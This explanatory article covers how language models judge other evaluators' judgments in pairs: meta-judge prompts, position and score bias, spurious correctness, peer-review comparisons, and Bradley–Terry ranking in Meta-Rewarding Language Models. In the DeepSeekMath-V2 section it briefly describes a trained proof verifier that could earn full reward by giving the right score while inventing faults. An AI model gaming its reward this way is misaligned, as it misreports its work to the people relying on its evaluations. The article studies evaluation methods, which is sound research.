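# Using language models to compare evaluators in pairs, and how such comparisons are tested

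## Judges, critiques and the evaluation of evaluators

Pairwise meta-evaluation means deciding which of two evaluations is better. In its most common current form, one large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) answers a question, other models grade the answer, and another reads two of those grades, with their reasons, and picks the better one.

People who build language models have to assess huge numbers of answers, both to compare models and to train them. Human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, often agree poorly with human opinion on complex or creative tasks. So models now do much of the grading. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) survey the work that followed in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* and report that researchers rarely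 examine these automated evaluators beyond comparing their output with human labels. Research that goes further is still new, and the survey's table of main results covers four projects.

### A question, a response and two judgments

Suppose a recipe calls for 300 grams of rice for four people, and a user asks a model how much to buy for ten. The model replies that ten is 2.5 times four, so the user needs 650 grams. This reply is the response, the text being evaluated. The model used the right method but multiplied incorrectly, since 300 times 2.5 is 750.

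Two evaluators now mark the response out of five. (An evaluator, or judge, can be a model, a metric or a person. Here both are models.)

- Judgment A: 2 out of 5. The scaling factor is correct, but 300 × 2.5 is 750, so the user would buy too little rice.
- Judgment B: 2 out of 5. The response is too brief and should have explained how to rinse and cook the rice.

A judgment is an evaluator's score or verdict on a response, usually with reasons. The reasons here also form a critique, a judgment in prose that names faults and may suggest corrections. Judgments A and B give the same score, but only A names the real fault. B criticizes the response for lacking cooking advice, which the user never requested.

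A meta-judge is a language model that assesses judgments or critiques. In the rice example, it receives the question, the response and both judgments, and should choose A. The usual way to test whether a meta-judge chooses well in general is to have human experts make the same choices and measure how often it agrees with them. Chern, Chern and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Trusted for Evaluation?*, call a test at this level meta-meta-evaluation. Their set-up differed slightly from the rice example. A group of models debated which of two responses was better, and their decisions served as the answer key for marking other evaluators. The debaters never read those evaluators' judgments.

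### What counting correct verdicts leaves out

Meta-evaluation is any assessment of how good an evaluator is, and most of it does not use a meta-judge. Researchers collect responses, obtain a gold label for each (the verdict they treat as correct, usually a human's), and calculate the agreement rate, which is the share of responses where the evaluator's verdict matches the gold label.

In *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) combined 25 openly available models with 15 ways of prompting them, and tested the resulting 375 evaluators on four datasets in which people had marked the better of two responses. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results, because evaluators often show position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because of its place in the prompt. With a plain prompt, the open models' accuracy ranged from 49.6%, no better than chance, to 84.5%.

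The same procedure gives both evaluators full marks on the rice question if human experts also give the response 2 out of 5, because both judgments then match the gold label. Both also get full marks if the gold label is simply "wrong". The agreement rate therefore cannot separate the evaluator that found the error from the one that missed it. Even so, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, describe reporting a single accuracy or agreement score as still the dominant convention.

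One could reply that the reasons don't matter. If the scores only feed a leaderboard, judgments A and B are worth exactly the same on this item. The trouble comes with the next item. An evaluator that marks down brevity will probably also mark down a short response that gives the correct 750 grams, and a test set with few such cases won't reveal it. Reasons are therefore evidence about how an evaluator will behave elsewhere. (This assumes that the written reasons reflect whatever produced the score, and a language model's stated reasons need not.)

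Real evaluators fairly often behave like the author of judgment B. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. A user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips, and human experts listed four points that bore on the choice between two responses. Both models picked the response that the experts preferred. o3's reasons matched three of the four points, including that the other response broke the length limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini's reasons matched none of them. It praised the emoji and credited the better response for carrying the label "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

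Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call this failure spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts that come with unsound reasons. On one dataset of human preferences, the models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B chose the right response almost equally often, 74.7% and 74.1% of the time, but their rates of spurious correctness were 59% and 40%. The exact levels deserve some caution because Google's Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference reasons, in this dataset by condensing human reviewers' comments, and decided which reasons matched them. Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest rate of spurious correctness of any model tested, 5.6%, as one would expect if the measure partly reflects resemblance to Gemini.

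Evaluators can be tested more reliably on mathematical proofs, because experts can say exactly where a proof fails. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs and asked eleven model configurations to verify them. When a correct verdict counted only if the reasons were also acceptable, the average rate of correctly rejecting invalid proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. The rate of correctly accepting valid proofs hardly changed, which makes sense because a valid proof has no fault to identify.

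Training can make the problem worse. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to verify proofs, rewarding it for scores close to those of experts. On a flawed proof, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the faults. They therefore added a second model to check whether the alleged faults existed and justified the score. When the reward included this model's feedback, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were no more accurate, so an agreement rate would not have shown the change. Because the second model supplied both the feedback and the quality ratings, some of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses which that model rated highly.

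### Two meanings of "pairwise"

In most of the literature, "pairwise" describes an evaluator that compares two responses and picks the better one. In Chern and colleagues' definition, the evaluator takes a criterion, a user's prompt and two responses, and returns "better", "equal" or "worse". In the rice example, it would compare the 650-gram response with one that gives 750 grams.

Pairwise meta-evaluation instead compares two evaluations of the same material. A system can use either kind of comparison without the other. For example, in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which introduced the term "LLM-as-a-Meta-Judge", the judge marks one response at a time on a five-point rubric, and the meta-judge then compares two such judgments of that response. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, use pairs at both levels: a critic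 compares two responses, and a critic of critics reads two critiques before giving its own answer to the original question.

| Work | What the evaluator does | What happens one level up |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Compares two responses | Researchers count matches with human labels |
| Shao and colleagues | Scores one proof | A model scores one analysis of the proof |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Scores one response | A model compares two judgments |
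| Wen and colleagues | Compares two responses | A person or model compares two critiques |

Only the last two rows contain pairwise meta-evaluation. Far more research exists on models that compare responses than on models that compare judgments, and its findings may not apply to both. For example, if evaluators favour the first of two responses, it is reasonable to guess that meta-judges favour the first of two judgments, but this would need to be measured.

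### What makes one judgment better

The instruction "choose the better judgment" hides at least four different questions, and two judgments can rank differently on each.

The simplest question for a meta-judge is which of two judgments has the correct verdict. A meta-judge that answers only this question serves the same purpose as an agreement rate, but without a gold label, and it has no basis for preferring either judgment when their scores are equal.

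A and B differ in the soundness of their reasons. Shao and colleagues define reasons as sound if the faults that the judgment names exist and justify the score. A judgment can read well and still fail this test. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, tested twelve models as judges of responses in seven languages and found that they can write reasons that fit their verdicts even where those verdicts contradict human preferences. A meta-judge that checks only whether the reasons support the score would pass such a judgment.

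A sound judgment can still have poor coverage. Suppose the user had also asked how much water to use, and the response had ignored this. Judgment A would then name only one of two faults. Wang and colleagues measure coverage as the share of the human experts' points that a model's reasons match. Each reason can match at most one point, so that a single vague complaint can't match everything, and every model is asked for the same number of reasons. The best of the 19 models they tested matched only about 40% of the experts' points.

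A critique can be sound without being very useful to the reader. "There is an arithmetic error" is a sound criticism of the rice response, but "300 × 2.5 is 750" lets the user fix it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested this difference on explanations of why a request was refused, counting an explanation as useful if changing exactly the facts it named would get the request through. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three model judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings barely distinguished explanations that worked from those that didn't. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, one judge, GPT-6 Luna, ranked a working explanation above a failing one about 97% of the time. Another, Qwen3.8-27B, did so 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The judges rated explanations of decisions rather than critiques of responses,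 and rated them one at a time, so applying the result to meta-judges is an inference. But it suggests that the wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of model.

### Why a model does the choosing

Cost is the most obvious reason to use language models for these comparisons. Mikhailov and colleagues paid annotators an average of $25 an hour, and each comparison of two responses, with written reasons on five criteria, took 12 minutes. Each comparison therefore cost $5, and the 2,205 in their dataset cost roughly $11,000, before any checking of the annotators' work. Comparing two critiques is unlikely to be much cheaper, because the annotator has to read the critiques as well as the response.

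Training needs far more comparisons than any such dataset contains. In each round, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* draws 5,000 prompts, picks one response to each, collects up to 11 judgments of that response and compares every pair of judgments in both orders, allowing up to 550,000 comparisons.

Critiques may help with tasks that people judge poorly. Finding the flaw in a long proof is hard, but checking a claim that step 14 divides by zero may be easy. Shao and colleagues argue that reviewing alleged faults is easier than finding them, and that models need fewer examples to learn to review faults. Wen and colleagues tested the idea on people, with 32 annotators and five sets of 64 exam questions. On school mathematics, the annotators got 66% right when they answered directly, 83% when they compared two earlier answers, and 91% when they also had two critiques to read.

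Part of that rise comes from reading more opinions. When Wen and colleagues compared the critics of critics with a majority vote among ordinary critics, at equal total effort, the advantage shrank to four points in mathematics, or two to three questions out of 64. It was under three points on a set of visual puzzles and about one point or less on the other three sets. When language models filled every role, the extra levels seldom improved much on the first answers, though the models reported in most detail are small and old. I read this as modest support for the idea that judging critiques is easier, more so for people than for models.

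A meta-judge may share the faults of the evaluators it compares. If it and the evaluator that wrote judgment B both favor long answers, it will choose B, and its output will not reveal the bias. The evidence for shared faults comes from studies of ordinary judging rather than meta-judging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a 2026 comparison of language models with a cheaper and faster kind of judge, found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one judge of that kind. That meta-judges share errors to the same degree is an inference from such results, but Silva and colleagues take the possibility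 seriously enough to conclude that stacking models to judge each other has limited value, since meta-judging mostly checks internal consistency and not truth.

A meta-judge's accuracy depends heavily on whether it has a trustworthy reference. Kong and colleagues used the open model gpt-oss-120b to mark other models' reasons against experts' analysis of each proof, and its marks agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. When the same model had to verify the proofs without that analysis, it correctly rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones, even when only its verdicts counted. A meta-judge choosing between two judgments without an answer key is in the second, harder situation.

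## What a meta-judge reads and what it is asked to decide

A meta-judge usually relies only on what it learned in training and on its prompt, the text that its operator gives it. The prompt contains the question, the response and the two evaluations, and may also include a rubric (rules for awarding points) or a reference answer. It also specifies whether the model should explain itself before deciding and which verdicts it may give. Changing any of these parts can change which evaluation wins.

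### The prompt in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* includes the full text of its meta-judge prompt, which makes it a convenient specimen. In that project a single model, initially Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes responses, judges them, and then acts as the meta-judge of its own judgments. The prompt tells it to determine "which judgment is more accurate according to the rubric". The rubric is the one that the model has already used as a judge. A response earns one point for each of the following:

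- It is relevant and gives some information.
- It addresses a substantial part of the question.
- It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
- It is clearly written as an AI assistant's answer, and is comprehensive and well organized.
- It is expertly tailored to the user's question and contains nothing extraneous.

The prompt then gives the question, the response and the two judgments, labelled A and B. Each judgment has a justification of up to 100 words and ends with a score, so the meta-judge reads both scores. The meta-judge must first explain its choice, considering whether each judgment follows the rubric, assesses the response accurately and applies the criteria consistently. It must then end its output with a line naming A or B as the winner. The prompt contains no reference answer and does not allow a tie.

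In the rice example, both judgments gave the 650-gram answer 2 out of 5. That seems right under this rubric, because an answer with the wrong quantity is relevant and addresses the question but isn't useful. The meta-judge therefore has to compare the reasons each judgment gave. It should choose judgment A, because nothing in the rubric supports judgment B's complaint about missing cooking advice, and the fifth point even rewards leaving out what the user didn't need.

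The example also shows a weakness in the rubric, which never mentions factual correctness. A meta-judge that reads the rubric literally could decide that the 650-gram answer deserves three or four points and that both judgments are too harsh.

### Early comparisons of critiques

Researchers were already using models to compare critiques in 2023. In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small model of that name to criticize other models' answers. To evaluate its critiques, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare them with critiques by three other models, on 352 questions with answers. GPT-4 had to say, without a detailed rubric, which critique "can point out key errors contained in the answer or provide constructive suggestions", and could choose either critique as significantly better, or neither. Human annotators received the same instruction.

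| Shepherd's opponent | Shepherd's win rate according to GPT-4 | According to human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| SelFee | 53.0% | 59.7% |
| ChatGPT | 56.0% | 49.6% |

(A verdict of "neither" apparently counts as half a win. Some of GPT-4's win rates on sets of 50 questions are odd numbers such as 47%, which would be 23.5 wins.)

Wang, Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's pairwise choices align well with human evaluation. That holds for Alpaca, which clearly lost to Shepherd under both, but it's less convincing for ChatGPT and SelFee. GPT-4 judged that Shepherd did better against ChatGPT than against SelFee, and the human annotators judged the reverse. On three of the seven datasets, GPT-4 and the annotators also disagreed about whether Shepherd or ChatGPT wrote the better critiques. The largest gap was on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks,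 where Shepherd won 66% of the time according to GPT-4 and 43% according to people. Samples of 50 are small, but chance alone probably doesn't explain a 23-point gap.

The question's wording also leaves some room for disagreement. In the rice example, judgment A points out the key error, but judgment B could qualify under the "or", since advice on rinsing and cooking is a constructive suggestion of a sort.

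Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) used a prompt in *CritiqueLLM* that deals with this problem. They had also trained a model to write critiques, and GPT-4 compared its critiques with those of other models on 100 randomly selected inputs. Each input contained two responses, so GPT-4 compared two critiques of the same pair. It could declare a win, a tie or a loss, and had to consider correctness first, then helpfulness, then informativeness. Under that order, judgment A beats judgment B no matter how helpful the cooking advice is.

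CritiqueLLM's critiques did better than ChatGPT's and about as well as GPT-4's own. They also did better than critiques from a version of CritiqueLLM trained on data from simpler prompts. People then checked GPT-4's verdicts and changed them where necessary. This makes the result more trustworthy, but Ke and colleagues report only the corrected verdicts, so readers can't tell how often GPT-4 was wrong. Because the checkers started from GPT-4's answer, they may have accepted some doubtful verdicts that they wouldn't have reached themselves.

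### Peer reviews written by models

A peer review evaluates a scientific paper, so choosing the better of two reviews of the same paper is pairwise meta-evaluation, though researchers who do this usually just call the model that chooses a judge. In *DeepReview*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called DeepReviewer-14B to review papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They then gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a paper and two reviews of it in random order, and the model declared a win, a loss or a tie on each of five criteria: constructive value, analytical depth, plausibility, technical accuracy and overall judgment.

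On papers from 2024, DeepReviewer won the overall judgment 88% of the time against reviews that OpenAI's o1 wrote within an earlier system, AI Scientist, and 80% of the time against reviews that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in the same system. It won 59% and lost 26% when Gemini, the judge, wrote the competing reviews. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge was objective, because Gemini mostly preferred another model's reviews to its own. But Gemini also helped to produce DeepReviewer's training data, which weakens the argument. It analysed the papers and checked reviewers' comments against them, so some of what it favoured in DeepReviewer's reviews may have come from its own work.

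Goyal, Parmar and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with more checks to test ScholarPeer, a set of cooperating agents, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that search the literature before writing a review. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could also search, compared ScholarPeer's reviews with those of other systems on 1,786 ICLR submissions. The reviews were anonymous and in random order. ScholarPeer's win rate depended on the opponent. It beat DeepReviewer-14B on 90.5% of papers and a single Gemini 3.1 Pro by 73% to 26%. Against Stanford's reviewing agent, on only 50 papers, it won 54% (27 to 23).

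Before the main comparison, Goyal and colleagues tested the judge against human experts on 100 papers. They report 88% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They describe the judge's correlation of 0.53 with the experts as strong, but it is only moderate. In a separate test, experts who didn't know which system had written which review compared ScholarPeer with five other systems, on 20 papers each, and consistently preferred it. The researchers also swapped the models, so that Claude wrote the reviews and Gemini judged them. ScholarPeer still won 90% against DeepReviewer-14B and about 79% against two other agent systems, so the preference for it doesn't depend on which of these two models is the judge.

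These projects made quite different choices:

| Work | Who compares | What the pair contains | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | The evaluator itself | Two judgments by one model | A or B |
| Wang, Yu and colleagues | GPT-4 | Critiques by two models | First, second or neither |
| Ke and colleagues | GPT-4, with human correction | Critiques by two models | Win, tie or lose |
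| Zhu and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Peer reviews by two systems | Win, tie or lose on five criteria |
| Goyal and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with search | Peer reviews by two systems | Win or lose on five criteria, with some undecided |

### One evaluator or two

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the same model writes all 11 judgments of a response, with some randomness in wording and scores. This suits training, which aims to find the judgments the model should imitate. The judgments also have much the same style, so the meta-judge can't just favour one author's style. However, the winner can only be as good as the best of the 11. If they all overlook the multiplication error in the rice answer, the meta-judge will still name a winner in each pair, and training may reward a judgment for being the better written of two wrong ones.

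To find out which evaluator is better, one has to compare judgments by different evaluators, as the other four projects do. Those judgments tend to differ in length, layout or tone in the same way in every pair. If the meta-judge usually chooses judgments with headed sections, and only one evaluator uses them, a 90% win rate may reflect that preference alone. Removing the evaluators' names doesn't solve this, because the differences in style remain.

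### References and reasoning

A reference answer turns part of the comparison into a simple check. If the prompt includes the answer that the user needs 750 grams, the meta-judge can confirm the main claim of judgment A without doing the multiplication. A reference doesn't guarantee a good verdict, though. Wang, Yu and colleagues found a case where GPT-4, scoring critiques one at a time, had the correct answer and still failed to recognize whether a critique had judged the response correctly.

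For peer reviews, a reference is just another reviewer's opinion. In *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) showed GPT-4o a set of expert reviews and asked which of two model-written reviews aligned better with them. Their own model won between 60% and 76% of the time, depending on the opponent. But this test measures how closely a review matches the experts' reviews, so a review gets no credit for finding a real flaw the experts missed.

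Human reviews may not be better than model-written ones. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, asked annotators to choose the better of two reviews of a paper. The annotators preferred GPT-5.2's reviews to human-written ones 90% of the time, and preferred reviews by the researchers' own model, InternReviewer, to human-written ones 85% of the time. Every rate in their results is a multiple of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 comparisons per system. Still, the result is in tension with their training method, which treats human reviews as the gold standard and rewards InternReviewer for resembling them. They chose this reward partly to avoid the position bias and high variance of model judges. Goyal and colleagues' judge had no gold-standard review to compare against and could search for evidence instead.

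A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on what comes before it. A meta-judge's explanation can therefore influence its verdict only if the explanation comes first. Otherwise, it can only justify a verdict already given.

Some evidence that explanations help comes from one level down, where evaluators compare responses. When Ke and colleagues trained CritiqueLLM without explanations, its agreement with human preferences fell from 58.8% to 51.6% without a reference answer, and from 70.6% to 60.2% with one. Leaving out the explanations also removed information from the training data, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning before the verdict. It is also an inference that meta-judges benefit to the same degree.

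Wang, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 to score single critiques. Their prompt told the model to check first whether the critique had judged the answer correctly, but also to start its reply with the score, so GPT-4 could not write out the check before scoring.

### Showing or hiding the scores

Hiding the scores could reverse a choice, as in this invented example. Two new judgments assess the 650-gram answer, which experts would score 2 on the five-point rubric.

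- Judgment C: 4 out of 5. The scaling factor is right, but 300 × 2.5 is 750, not 650.
- Judgment D: 2 out of 5. The quantity is wrong, so the answer isn't useful.

With the scores visible, a careful meta-judge should pick D. An answer with the wrong quantity shouldn't earn the third point, so C's score of 4 doesn't fit its finding. With the scores hidden, C looks better, because both judgments report that the quantity is wrong but only C locates the mistake and gives the right number.

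Which judgment is better depends on what it is for. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* averages the scores to decide which responses the model should learn from, so an accurate score matters most and D is better. A user about to buy rice, however, would prefer C.

A meta-judge that sees the scores can also come to rely on them instead of the reasons. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the meta-judge chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round of training and 98% in the second. The higher score may often be the right one, so 63% isn't necessarily a fault. At 98%, though, the reasons can hardly affect the choice. If shown the scores, a meta-judge like that would pick C simply because 4 is more than 2.

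A prompt can include scores but limit how the model uses them. Ke and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two responses using an earlier critique of each, including its scores. They told GPT-4 that the scores were "for reference only" and that it must not mention them. If the overall scores were far apart, GPT-4 was to follow them unless a critique contained an obvious error. If they were close, it could depart from them but had to explain why. Ke and colleagues did not test whether the same instructions would restrain a meta-judge.

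The reviews in Zhu and colleagues' comparison consisted of a summary, strengths, weaknesses and suggestions, with no rating among the listed parts. A meta-judge can still roughly infer the score when a review calls a paper "excellent, with minor flaws".

### One verdict or several, and whether to allow ties

A single overall verdict doesn't show how the meta-judge weighs different qualities. When both systems had web search, ScholarPeer beat a Claude-based version of an older system, AgentReview, by 55% to 45% overall. It won on constructive value and on assessing the paper's significance (66% to 19%), but lost on technical accuracy (31% to 36%) and analytical depth (30% to 59%). Someone who mainly wants a reviewer to catch technical errors might reasonably choose AgentReview, even though it lost overall.

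Separate criteria are only useful if the model can judge each of them, and some are probably harder than others. *LitReview Arena* (2026) tested this with a Qwen model that judged literature reviews rather than other judges. Its verdicts on whether a review covered the expected papers correlated with experts' verdicts at 0.55. It did worse on whether claims had support, on structure and on research suggestions, where it struggled to tell good analysis from plausible but incorrect statements. If this carries over to meta-judging, a meta-judge may be better at noticing that a critique covers four faults than at checking whether those faults are real.

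In the DeepReview comparisons, Gemini could declare a tie. Against o1's reviews of 2024 papers, DeepReviewer won on technical accuracy in 25% of comparisons, lost in 12% and tied in 63%. On overall judgment, only 5% were ties. Gemini therefore usually preferred one review overall even when it found no difference in accuracy, which suggests that its overall verdicts depended mostly on constructive value and depth, where DeepReviewer won almost 90% of the time.

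Ties make win rates harder to compare across projects. DeepReviewer's win rate for technical accuracy is 25% if ties count as failures to win, 57% if each tie counts as half a win, and 68% if ties are left out. All three are valid, but a reader needs to know which one a paper uses.

A forced choice avoids this problem and gives a usable answer for every pair, which is convenient for training. But it also produces a winner when the judgments are equally good, and the choice may then depend on something irrelevant, such as their order. The software in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* partly allows for this by recording a zero for a tie or an unreadable answer, although the prompt provides for neither.

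### Choosing the items

For each question, the model in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* writes and judges up to seven different responses. Only the response whose scores have the highest variance (a measure of spread) goes to the meta-judge. If a response's 11 scores are six 2s and five 4s, the variance is about 1, and if all 11 are 5s, it is zero.

Selecting for spread focuses the comparisons on responses where the evaluator is uncertain and its judgments differ, but it misses the evaluator's confident mistakes. If all 11 judgments give the 650-gram answer full marks, that answer won't reach the meta-judge as long as another response to the same question has any spread in its scores. Selecting for spread also makes the two scores in a pair differ more often, so a meta-judge that favors high scores can more often choose by score alone.

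Wang, Yu and colleagues instead sampled 50 items from each of six public datasets and added 52 recent questions from Reddit, while Ke and colleagues selected their 100 inputs at random. Sampling like this wastes some comparisons on judgments that barely differ, but it better shows how often one evaluator beats another in ordinary use. For example, if two evaluators give equally good judgments on 80% of items, an evaluator that wins 70% of the remaining items is better on only 14% of all items and worse on 6%.

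## Turning comparisons into a ranking

A meta-judge chooses between two judgments at a time, but most uses require comparing more than two. Someone training a judge needs the best and worst of a dozen judgments, and someone choosing an evaluator needs several evaluators ranked in order. The verdicts may also contradict one another. The usual solution, similar to chess ratings, is to have a computer find the scores for each judgment or evaluator that best fit the verdicts.

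### From 110 verdicts to a battle matrix

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* describes such a ranking of single judgments in detail. Its experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was small even for 2024, so the results are mostly of historical interest. But the procedure would work with any model.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on human-ranked responses so that it could act as a judge. Over the next four rounds, the model produced all its own training data. Each ranking started from the 11 judgments of the response whose scores varied most. The meta-judge read each of the 55 possible pairs in both orders, giving 110 verdicts.

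The researchers also weighted each win by position. Suppose the judgment listed first won 60 verdicts and the one listed second won 40. The weights are then:

- weight of a win from first position = second-position wins / all wins = 40/100 = 0.4
- weight of a win from second position = first-position wins / all wins = 60/100 = 0.6

A win from the favored position therefore counts for less. The credit that judgment P earns against judgment Q, written B(P,Q), is 0.4 if P won when listed first, plus 0.6 if P won when listed second. The grid of all these credits is the battle matrix. For a single pair, the possibilities include:

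| What the meta-judge did | Credit to P | Credit to Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chose P in both orders | 1.0 | 0 |
| Chose whichever came first, both times | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chose whichever came second, both times | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chose P when P came first, unreadable answer in the other order | 0.4 | 0 |
| Chose P when P came second, unreadable answer in the other order | 0.6 | 0 |

When reversing the order flips the verdict, both judgments get equal credit whatever the weights are, because reading the pair in both orders has already cancelled the position bias. The weights affect the credit within a pair only when one of the two orders produces a tie or an unreadable answer.

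They also affect how heavily a split pair counts in the next step. A pair with a consistent winner has a total weight of 1.0, while a split pair has 0.8 if the first position won both times and 1.2 if the second did. The lower weight seems reasonable, since the meta-judge's verdict changed with the order, but it's hard to see why an inconsistent verdict should count for more than a consistent one.

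### Fitting the scores

The next step gives each judgment a score, s. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, turns two scores into a probability:

P(m beats n) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(m) − s(n)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each side, a lead of one means 73% and a lead of two means 88%. The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make this sum, taken over all ordered pairs, as large as possible:

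sum of B(m,n) × log P(m beats n)

This is maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the scores that make the observed results most probable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. The examples here set the average score to zero.

Suppose there are only three judgments, P, Q and R. The meta-judge prefers P to Q and Q to R in both orders, but between P and R it picks whichever comes first. With the weights above, P has earned 1.4 credits, Q 1.0 and R 0.4. The best-fitting scores are 0.91 for P, 0 for Q and −0.91 for R. These scores give P a 71% chance against Q and an 86% chance against R. The pair P and Q carries 1.0 credit and the pair P and R carries 0.8, so P's expected credit is 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.86 = 1.4, which matches what it earned. In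 the best fit, each judgment's expected credit always equals the credit it earned.

If the meta-judge had instead picked whichever of P and R came second, that pair would carry 1.2 credits and the scores would shrink to 0.65, 0 and −0.65. The order would stay the same here, but among 11 judgments, several of which may be nearly tied, such a change could decide which one ranks first.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* calls the results Elo scores, after the chess rating system. On the usual Elo scale, one unit of s is about 174 points, so P leads Q by roughly 160 points. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

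The judgments with the highest and lowest scores form a training pair. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the model more likely to write the higher-scoring judgment and less likely to write the other. Because the meta-judge also favored long judgments, the researchers threw out pairs whose higher-scoring judgment exceeded 1,100 characters in the first round or 1,000 in the second.

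When every competitor is compared with every other and all pairs carry equal weight, the fitted order matches the order by total wins, so adding up the credits would usually have picked the same two judgments as winner and loser. The fit is more useful when some pairs are never compared, or when the size of a lead matters.

### Judgments that never lose

If the data contain only P's two wins over Q, the fit has no finite solution, because a larger lead for P always fits better. A lead of 1 gives a log-likelihood of −0.31 per win, a lead of 3 gives −0.05 and a lead of 10 gives −0.00005. A judgment that wins all 20 of its verdicts against ten others has no best finite score either. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that the optimum gives an undefeated item a score of positive infinity.

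A best fit can fail to exist even when no competitor is undefeated. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) states that a best fit exists only if a chain of wins leads from every competitor to every other. The three-judgment example meets this condition because P beat Q, Q beat R, and R beat P once in the split pair. Without R's one win, the scores would grow without limit.

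Regularization fixes this by adding a small penalty on extreme scores. Newman uses a prior (an assumption about the scores before any results come in) equivalent to giving each competitor one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. If P has beaten Q in both orders, for one credit in total, this prior gives P a lead of 1.06, or a 74% chance of beating Q. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) instead uses a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared scores, which gives P a lead of 3.4, or a 97% chance, from the same credit. The difference between 74% and 97% therefore comes entirely from the penalty. The choice of penalty matters much less with thousands of comparisons, but a huge Elo lead after a short clean sweep is weak evidence of how large the real gap is.

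The formula in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* includes no regularization. This is harmless when a single judgment is undefeated, because the procedure only needs to identify the top judgment. The problem becomes more common if the meta-judge nearly always prefers the judgment with the higher score. When every judgment that gives a 5 beats every judgment that gives a 4, no chain of wins leads from the 4s back to the 5s, so the computed scores depend on when the software stops searching. The meta-judge was close to always preferring the higher score by the second round of training.

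### What the ranking did in training

The trained model wrote better responses. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds. A baseline with the same length controls but no meta-judge reached 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the trained model finished at 29.1% and the baseline at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points, so the difference could be due to chance.

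The researchers also tested the model as a judge of responses. Each figure below is the share of response pairs on which its average scores agreed with GPT-4 or with people:

| Judge | GPT-4, fixed pairs | GPT-4, judge's own picks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.0% | 55.8% | 62.8% |
| After fine-tuning as a judge | 51.5% | 61.7% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 56.5% | 60.1% | 57.7% |
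| Round 2 | 55.1% | 61.6% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 58.6% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 57.4% | 64.5% | 63.0% |
| Baseline without a meta-judge, round 4 | 53.0% | 64.4% | 61.5% |

The fixed pairs are 170 pairs of responses on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders, so the final 4.5-point advantage over the baseline amounts to fewer than eight of them. For the middle column, each judge picked the best and worst of seven responses, and GPT-4 then compared those two. The researchers emphasize a 12-point advantage over the baseline in round 2, with ties excluded (72.3% against 60.0%), but it shrank to under one point by round 4.

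Agreement with people peaked after round 2, then fell almost to its starting level. The researchers suspect that the model's responses had become less similar to the human-written ones in this test. Rounds 3 and 4 also included no training on judging, only on responses. The evidence that the ranked judgments produced a better judge is fairly weak. There is stronger evidence that something in the procedure improved the responses, although it also relies on GPT-4 as the judge.

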